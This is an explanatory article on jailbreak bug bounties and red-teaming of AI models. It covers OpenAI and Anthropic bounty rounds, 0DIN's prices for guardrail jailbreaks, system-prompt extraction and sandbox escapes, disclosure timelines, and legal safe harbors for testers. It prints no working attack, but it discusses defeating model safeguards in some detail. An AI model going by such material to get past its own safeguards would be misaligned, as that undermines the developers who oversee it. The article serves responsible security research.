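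OpenAI made its challenge more specific over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required the winning prompt to avoid triggering moderation, which the earlier round for ChatGPT agent did not. Both rounds offered a second prize of $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several prompts. OpenAI listed no such prize for the GPT-5.5 round.

When OpenAI made the programme permanent, it raised the award for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The new announcement refers to the reward for "a universal jailbreak" but doesn't repeat the earlier rule that only the first one wins. Applicants may want to ask OpenAI whether that rule still applies before they start. If OpenAI now pays for each new jailbreak, as Anthropic does, they run less risk of working for months and going unpaid because someone else finished first.

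OpenAI didn't say in its July 2026 announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes. Anthropic has disclosed a little more about its testing of Fable 5. Value the Markets reports that more than 1,000 hours of external bounty testing before launch found no universal jailbreak.

A thousand hours without a success is encouraging, but it can't show that no universal jailbreak exists. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, that rate could still be as high as about one every 330 hours, at 95% confidence. Ten people working full-time would put in that many hours in about a week. The estimate also assumes that the participants were as skilled as the attackers Anthropic is worried about.

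After that launch, Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Researchers can submit potential jailbreaks for review, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention payment.

### Why they pay for universal jailbreaks

Someone planning serious harm usually needs answers to a series of questions. Suppose there are ten, and an attacker has an independent 80% chance of finding a separate jailbreak for each. The attacker then gets all ten answers only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A universal jailbreak removes most of this difficulty. Anthropic similarly notes in its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks that when harm takes several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them.

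A fixed set of questions is also practical because it gives both sides a fairly clear test of success. Staff then don't have to decide how much each odd answer is worth.

Anthropic's draft scale rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. It combines scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 regardless of the other scores, even if it works on many tasks.

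Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Anthropic can also raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak if a single output is severe enough, such as a hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is unreliable. This weakens the case for paying only for universal jailbreaks, because a company that does so gives someone who finds one very dangerous answer no financial reason to report it, though they may have other reasons. OpenAI's discretionary awards for partial success could cover such a finding, but only if it concerns one of the test questions.

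### 0DIN's prices for flaws in other companies' models

Someone with a narrow jailbreak may still find a buyer. 0DIN, short for 0Day Investigative Network, belongs to Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Its listed prices cover flaws in both models and applications:

| Type of flaw | What the tester achieves | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt extraction | The model reveals its system prompt | $100 |
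| Guardrail jailbreak | The model produces restricted content | $500–$1,000 |
| Interpreter jailbreak | Code escapes the model's isolated workspace | $2,500 |
| Content manipulation | False or harmful material enters data the model uses or produces | $5,000 |
| Weights and layers disclosure | The tester obtains or deduces the model's parameters and design | $15,000 |
| Read violation | An application discloses data it shouldn't | $1,000–$5,000 |
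| Write violation | An application changes data without authorisation | $2,500–$7,500 |
| Execute violation | An application runs unauthorised commands or code | $5,000–$15,000 |

The first five prices come from a June 2026 copy of 0DIN's *Program Scope* for models. The others come from 0DIN's *Program Scope* for applications.

0DIN's prices are uncertain. It marks prompt extraction "N/A" for every model on its list, so it probably never pays the $100. That makes sense for Claude, since Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts itself. But 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* puts system-prompt extraction in the medium tier, at $2,500. The October 2026 terms also allow a guardrail jailbreak to rate as high as the $5,000 tier, five times the maximum on the June list. A researcher can send a short summary first, and 0DIN promises to reply within three business days with a decision on scope and a likely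 price range.

0DIN partly solves the problem of duplicate reports, which Google gave as a reason for not paying for jailbreaks. For a low-severity flaw, the first reporter receives the full bounty, the second receives half and the third receives a fifth. Later reporters share the credit but receive no money. A $500 jailbreak therefore costs 0DIN at most $850, however many people report it. Staff still have to spot duplicates, but a mistake about the second or third report costs less than it would if 0DIN paid only the first reporter.

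0DIN also sells a scanner, collections of test prompts and software that detects attacks, and it turns validated submissions into material for its customers. A jailbreak can be valuable to 0DIN even if the model's maker never fixes it. 0DIN's terms don't make clear whether customers may receive a working test prompt before the maker has dealt with the problem.

0DIN can't authorise the tests it pays for. It encourages researchers to use test accounts and avoid disrupting services, but its terms contain no statement that OpenAI, Anthropic or any other model maker has agreed to the testing, and no promise to protect researchers from those companies.

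A tester can avoid risking a vendor account by choosing a model that anyone may download and running it on their own computer. BLOOM, which is on 0DIN's list, is one such model. The model's licence may still restrict what the tester does with it.

For an injection that harms another user, the vendor's bounty is usually a better choice than 0DIN. 0DIN's application list includes OpenAI's browser Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot, but OpenAI and Microsoft also pay for such flaws and authorise testing that follows their rules. 0DIN accepts only unreported flaws, so a tester can't sell it a finding they have already reported to the vendor.

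Contests also pay for jailbreaks. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading companies. Before entering, participants should check whether the model makers have agreed to the contest and whether that agreement covers tests outside the contest's website.

### When the finder may publish

| Programme | When the finder may publish |
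|---|---|
| Anthropic's public bounty | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Google | After reasonable notice; Google must have had time to fix the flaw for a reward to be paid |
| Microsoft | Once Microsoft has fixed the flaw and marked the case resolved |
| OpenAI's bounty, 2024 rules | After OpenAI's security team authorises it |
| 0DIN, after a contract | When 0DIN makes the flaw public |
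| Anthropic's private programme | Only with express consent, even if the flaw is fixed |
| OpenAI's biology programmes | No general right; participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |

Google's rule gives finders the most freedom. Brown and Jaycox write that "we buy bugs, not silence" and that Google doesn't try to control which flaws people disclose or how. Google often comments on drafts that researchers share before publishing. The only penalty Brown and Jaycox mention for publishing too early is losing the reward. Ordinary jailbreaks don't earn a reward, so this penalty does little to deter people who find one from publishing early.

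Anthropic likewise supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it tells them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until they have written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving it. A researcher who never gets a reply would risk breaking the rule by publishing. It is unclear whether the rule applies to jailbreaks, because it refers to a "discovered vulnerability" and Anthropic puts jailbreaks outside the programme in the same document. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic asked people submitting reports to mention any plans to publish. Doing so in the first email is still a good way to find out whether Anthropic objects.

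Microsoft's rule works well for a flaw that gets fixed, but its guidelines don't cover a report that Microsoft closes without a fix, which is likely for an ordinary jailbreak.

Participants in the private programmes may disclose far less. Those in Anthropic's may say that the programme exists and that they take part, but they need permission to reveal the jailbreaks, the test questions, details of the filters or the names of other participants. Anthropic may use, share and publish everything they submit, indefinitely. OpenAI's agreement for the ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 rounds covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", so participants might not be free to report even failed attempts to break the model.

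Academics have reason to be careful about signing the agreement, because it could stop them from publishing their findings. A student could win $35,000 and still lack the published chapter they need. The agreement might also make it hard to publish related independent work, because the company could suspect that it drew on the private programme. Keeping dated notes of earlier work would help, as would asking for a written exception before joining.

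### Reasons for delay and reasons to publish

The usual reason for delay is that publication helps attackers until the company has fixed the flaw. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for how easily an attacker can obtain it, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating even though the model hasn't changed.

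With ordinary software, this reason no longer applies once customers have the fix. A jailbreak may never be completely fixed, and a prompt that the company's newest model resists may still work on an older model or a competitor's. This is a serious argument for withholding the exact wording, and 0DIN's rules suggest that it is more than an excuse for vendors to protect their reputations. 0DIN publishes application flaws within 30 days if it can't reach the vendor after repeated attempts, and otherwise gives the vendor up to 120 days. It sets no deadline for model flaws, which it publishes only once it decides that they no longer materially affect mainstream models.

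The test questions also need to be kept private, because developers could train a model to refuse the published questions while leaving it vulnerable to similar ones, and the challenge would no longer measure much. A list of good questions about biological weapons might also help someone planning to make such a weapon.

These arguments are much weaker for results than for prompts. A company could publish how many people took part, how many hours they spent, how many jailbreaks it accepted and how long it took to respond, without helping an attacker much. If the company then claimed that nobody had succeeded, outsiders could judge whether the model was strong or few people had taken part. The figure of 1,000 hours spent on Fable 5 is a start, but it would be more useful alongside the number of narrow jailbreaks found in that time.

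Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* finds that generative AI lacks well-established norms for disclosing flaws and that some companies have suspended researchers who reported them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the same work, describes researchers who fear losing their accounts or their chances of a job at an AI company. Companies give explicit permission to test only through selective access programmes, which favour people with connections to the leading companies. If those programmes also impose secrecy, their participants are often less free than other researchers to discuss what they find.

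### A standard report for every affected company

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) proposed that researchers use standard flaw reports and that affected developers share them. At present, if one prompt jailbreaks four companies' assistants, the tester mostly has to notify each company alone. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic asked testers to report separately to each affected organisation, and the companies' forms differ greatly. With a standard report, the tester could describe the method once and then list the models, dates and success rates. The companies could also compare reports more easily and notice when two people had found the same weakness.

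Sharing the reports is harder than standardising them. Somebody has to decide which companies are affected, and these could include every shop with a chatbot built on one of the four models. Each additional recipient also makes it more likely that a working prompt will leak. A sensible compromise might be to send the full prompt only to the model makers and give everyone else a description of the risk.

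Current confidentiality rules also hinder shared reports. Anthropic promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other companies' services, so a tester may tell OpenAI that a prompt works on ChatGPT. But if Anthropic's confidentiality rule applies to jailbreaks, the tester needs written confirmation before adding that the prompt also works on Claude, which a shared report would state.

Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, because the industry has no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks and respond to them. A common scale would let companies agree on how serious a jailbreak is, but they would still need to agree on who else to tell and how soon.

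## Protection from lawsuits and account bans

Anyone who reports a jailbreak admits to making one, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies forbid. The company might thank them, close their account or, in principle, sue. Most of the promises companies publish are about lawsuits, although a company is more likely to close an account than to sue.

### The legal risks in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. It also allows civil lawsuits. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out that an AI developer could use the law to sue researchers who access a model in unintended ways, though they add that applying it to attacks on AI models is complicated.

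In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States*. The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022) explains that the ban on unauthorised access doesn't apply to people who are authorised to access data but use it for an impermissible purpose. A subscriber who gets an assistant to say a rude word seems to be in a similar position, since they are allowed to use the assistant but not in that way.

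Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Software can be copyrighted too, so people who test it worry about this law. A wilful violation for "private financial gain" can be a crime, which may concern testers hoping for a bounty.

Breaking the terms of service can also be a breach of contract. The company can close the account or sue for its losses, though it would struggle to prove any loss from a test that only produced one rude word.

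Lawsuits over jailbreaks seem to be rare, but companies have made related accusations. Longpre and colleagues note that when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases against good-faith security research. Section *9-48.000* of the department's manual defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must also try to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner doesn't count as good faith.

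Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says the department's definition "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. For example, a study of whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice looks for a flaw, but probably not a security flaw. Jailbreaks are harder to classify because they defeat a protection, but the companies exclude them from their security bounties.

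This gap matters less for someone who stays in their own session, because another part of the policy protects people whatever their purpose. Prosecutors may not claim that a user exceeded their authorised access solely by breaking the terms of a web service open to the public. They must show that code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as user accounts, and that the defendant knowingly entered an area closed to them. Someone who makes a chatbot swear for fun is therefore as safe from this charge as a linguist studying refusals.

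Whether a test across two accounts is protected depends more on the definition of research. If the assistant in a tester's first account reveals an order from the second, it has crossed the boundary between accounts, even though the tester owns both.

The policy guides prosecutors but gives defendants no rights they could enforce in court. It also has no effect on civil liability, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. In *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that some states' anti-hacking laws are even broader than the CFAA. A tester outside the United States would have to check local law instead.

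A ban can also change the tester's legal position. The department considers authorisation ended once the owner expressly revokes it, for example in an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter that the person received and understood. It isn't clear whether an automated suspension notice would be enough, but a tester who receives one and opens a new account to finish an experiment may be taking a bigger legal risk than with the original jailbreak.

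### The 2024 request for a copyright exemption

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201. Security researchers already have one, and nobody opposed its renewal in 2024, according to the Federal Register (2024). In the same review, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne and others wanted the proposed exemption to include research on other harmful outputs, because they feared the security exemption might not cover it.

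The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommends refusing the request, mainly because researchers probably don't need an exemption. The office examined three barriers that they had described:

| Barrier | Why getting past it probably isn't circumvention |
|---|---|
| Accounts | A researcher who opens a new account after a ban still signs in with valid credentials |
| Rate limits | They require users to hold back, whereas an access control requires them to supply something, such as a password |
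| Guardrails | Countless ordinary prompts pass through them, and the record didn't show that systems process jailbreak prompts differently |

The office concluded that the real obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms. Even with an exemption, a company could still ban a researcher for breaking its terms. The office also worried that granting an exemption might imply that similar conduct not covered by it was illegal.

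The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency that comments on these requests, supported an exemption. It agreed with the Copyright Office about new accounts and rate limits. It also thought that using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt the model had been trained to keep secret could count as circumvention, but the Copyright Office was not persuaded.

The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted all the recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office, who said the refusal was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy".

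The refusal is somewhat reassuring for testers, because the office responsible for these exemptions thinks the law probably doesn't apply to jailbreak prompts. However, a court could disagree, and the office considered only AI systems that companies run online. An exemption would also have left other risks, such as claims under the CFAA (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*).

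For the next review, now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office asked for petitions by 24 August 2026 and published its proposed rules on 28 October. Exemptions granted in this review would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

### What a safe harbor clause promises

A company can't change these laws, but it can declare that it authorises certain research and won't sue over it. How much this protects a tester depends on the wording. The table compares Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026, GitHub's separate page on legal protection and the AI template that HackerOne offers its customers.

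| | Anthropic | GitHub | HackerOne's AI template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected conduct | Good-faith efforts to find and disclose vulnerabilities under its policy | Research within the bounty rules, and accidental or good-faith violations of them | Good-faith testing of an AI system for flaws or unintended outcomes |
| Who judges good faith | Anthropic alone | GitHub alone | Doesn't give the company the final say |
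| Conflicting terms of service | No waiver | Limited waiver for bounty research | Limited exemption for AI research |
| Lawsuits by others | No promise of help | Will make known that the tester complied | Will do so on request, if it has the information |

Anthropic's promise not to sue applies only if the tester made a good-faith effort "in our sole determination", so in a dispute Anthropic would decide whether the promise applied. It generally presumes good faith from people who follow its guidelines.

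HackerOne argues that a company should not make this decision alone, because its first reaction may not reflect the accepted standard. The company and the researcher should try to agree, and look to common practice if they can't. This advice is in HackerOne's guidance for companies. The template itself only defines good faith and includes no way to settle a disagreement.

HackerOne's approach seems fairer, though a company has to form some opinion before deciding whether to sue. The difference would matter most in court, where a tester could ask a judge to apply HackerOne's definition to the facts. Under Anthropic's wording, the tester might first have to show that Anthropic's judgement was dishonest or unreasonable.

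GitHub also reserves the sole right to judge good faith, but its clause is more generous in other ways. It considers research that follows its policy "authorized" under the CFAA and the DMCA, and waives DMCA claims over technical protections on products in the bounty's scope. It also waives conflicting restrictions in its site policies, though only for research under the bounty, so a test that the bounty permits isn't a violation even if GitHub's ordinary terms prohibit it.

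Anthropic has no such waiver, so a tester could be safe from a lawsuit and still lose their account for breaking the usage policy. Its clause is also slightly circular, because it requires testers to comply with all applicable laws, but whether a test is legal under the CFAA may depend on whether Anthropic authorised it. Anthropic doesn't expressly do so. This is presumably unintentional, and a sentence like GitHub's would remove the doubt.

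Anthropic's guidelines also exclude anyone who is on a US sanctions list or lives in a country "that has been sanctioned by the United States Government", regardless of what they do. The US has imposed some form of sanctions on many countries, so a tester living abroad might want to ask how broadly Anthropic interprets this rule.

None of the three texts can stop another company from suing. GitHub reduces the risk by limiting what it shares. If a report affects another company, GitHub may pass on its substance only after telling the tester and getting that company's written commitment not to take legal action. It shares the tester's name only if the tester agrees in writing, although a court could order it to disclose more. Anthropic also protects testers' names, but it reserves the right to share a report's details with third parties as needed and doesn't require them to promise anything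 first.

A company may also change its policy while a tester is at work. Anthropic applies the old policy to vulnerabilities disclosed before an update. Someone who tests in April and reports in June could therefore come under rules introduced in May. HackerOne advises companies not to withdraw protection retroactively once it has applied to a piece of research. That advice would cover the April test.

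### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbors

When Longpre and colleagues published their proposal in March 2024, most of the safe harbors they found covered only traditional security flaws. The 23 researchers asked AI companies to extend legal protection to research on any behaviour that a usage policy forbids. They also asked for a technical safe harbor, which would protect researchers from account bans, because a promise not to sue is little help to researchers who have lost access to their accounts.

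Under the technical safe harbor, a company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It would not restrict research on the grounds that the findings might hurt its interests, and it would reinstate accounts it had wrongly suspended. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

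The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. They describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who investigated whether the image generator Midjourney plagiarises existing pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his accounts without warning or explanation. According to the paper, the lost subscriptions quickly added up to hundreds of dollars.

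They also compared the policies of seven AI companies. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process. Yet Midjourney suspended researchers most often, so a formal appeals process evidently isn't enough to protect them.

The Copyright Office examined some of this evidence for its 2024 review and found it unpersuasive. It noted that Southen had opened two more accounts and completed the project, although Midjourney banned those too. Another team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak experiment partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. But that team tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble, and the office found many similar studies.

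Suspensions happen, but the evidence doesn't show how often. Published studies come from researchers who were able to finish their work, so they probably understate the problem. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own sample, which leaves out people who decided not to do such research.

OpenAI added research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety to its safe harbor after reading an early draft of the proposal. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Klyman and colleagues report that some companies were sympathetic, but that several said they would not change their practices until the government made them. Klyman's group wanted Congress to protect AI research in a proposed law on access to social media data.

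### HackerOne's AI Research Safe Harbor

HackerOne launched its Gold Standard Safe Harbor in November 2022, which defines good-faith research almost the same way the Justice Department does (HackerOne, 2022). It announced a separate text for AI research on 20 January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026).

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers testing for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The main addition is "unintended outcome", which covers a chatbot saying something its makers didn't want, even if nobody's security is at risk. The statement also drops the requirement that testing be the researcher's sole purpose, so a student who jailbreaks a model partly for a dissertation and partly out of curiosity would qualify more easily.

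The AI version is narrower in other respects. HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* waives any terms of service that conflict with good-faith research, while the AI version exempts research only "on a limited basis". The AI version also gives copying a system to build a competing product as an example of conduct that may not count as good faith.

The AI text applies to research "reported to us while this program is active". Someone who tries fifty prompts and finds nothing has little to report, so it isn't clear whether the promise covers them. Sending the company a short note about the failed attempts might resolve this.

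Adopting the text doesn't widen a programme's scope, but scope can affect the legal protection because the promise not to sue over bypassed safeguards refers to "the AI system in scope". If a company lists its website but not its chatbot, a jailbreaker should ask whether the chatbot is covered before relying on the text.

There is little sign that the large AI vendors have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement, although it listed Anthropic among its customers. In May 2026, both safe harbor fields were blank in HackerOne's record for Anthropic's bounty. The record for Anthropic's disclosure programme, which closed the same day, showed the Gold Standard, but its AI field was blank. A blank field might only mean that HackerOne recorded nothing with that version of the policy, but Anthropic's "sole determination" clause also suggests that it prefers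 its own terms.

GitHub also uses its own wording, and OpenAI runs its bounties on Bugcrowd. On HackerOne, pwnkit's developers found even the older text in only 171 of 590 programmes (29%).

### Telling a researcher from an attacker

Companies have a good reason to hesitate over a technical safe harbor. If a researcher and a would-be poisoner type the same question about toxins, staff can't tell from the prompt which is which, so they need other information. Asking users to declare that they are doing research wouldn't work, because the poisoner would do the same.

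Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, government bodies or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance. An approved researcher would use a key that identifies the organisation, which would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. The company whose product is being tested would no longer decide which researchers to approve, but it could still choose only friendly partners. The arrangement would also do little for independent testers who have no university or nonprofit to vouch for them.

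The alternative is to review suspensions afterwards. A researcher who lost an account could appeal, and the company would have to explain its decision and reinstate accounts used for legitimate work. Longpre and colleagues would like independent organisations to help review these appeals. The researcher could support an appeal with dated notes, a report sent promptly to the company and evidence that they had published nothing dangerous.

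Deciding afterwards whether a tester followed the rules works well for protection from lawsuits, because attackers who broke the rules can't claim it. It works less well for account suspensions, which are partly meant to stop harm in progress. By the time a company sees whether someone reports a dangerous answer, that person already has it. Suspending the account first and hearing the appeal quickly seems a reasonable compromise for questions about weapons, but excessive for prompts that only produce a rude word.

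Klyman and colleagues go further, arguing that safety testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. That claim is too strong, since some attackers are less capable than a foreign government and a protected research account would be worth stealing. Their argument does show that suspending researchers also carries a risk, because the company may never hear about a flaw that others are already using.

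### Protection for a jailbreak in one's own session

Suppose a tester uses one personal account, touches nobody else's data and gets an assistant to say something it should have refused. In the United States, their position today is roughly this:

| Risk | Main protection | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking charge | The Justice Department's policy on terms of service | The department could change it, and state laws differ |
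| Copyright claim | The Copyright Office's view that jailbreak prompts probably aren't circumvention | A court could disagree, especially about system prompts |
| Lawsuit by the company | A safe harbor that covers research on models | Whether the company's current text includes jailbreaks |
| Closed account | An appeal, if the company offers one | How long it takes and who decides |

Anthropic's safe harbor probably doesn't cover jailbreak testing, because it applies to vulnerability research under the bounty policy, which puts jailbreaks out of scope. Anthropic does invite people to email it about jailbreaks they encounter. It is unlikely to sue someone who does, since that would discourage others from reporting, but the invitation isn't a promise not to sue. OpenAI's 2024 promise to protect research on models would help more, if it still applies.

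None of the vendors' public rules discussed here contain the full technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Testing from a separate account may not protect the tester's main account, because companies can also ban the credit card or email address linked to the test account.

Asking the vendor before testing is probably the best protection, especially at Anthropic, whose usage policy requires prior authorisation. GitHub treats contact before a test as "a significant factor" in judging good faith, and HackerOne tells researchers in its template to ask about anything they are unsure of. If the vendor closes the account anyway, the tester can attach the vendor's reply to an appeal.
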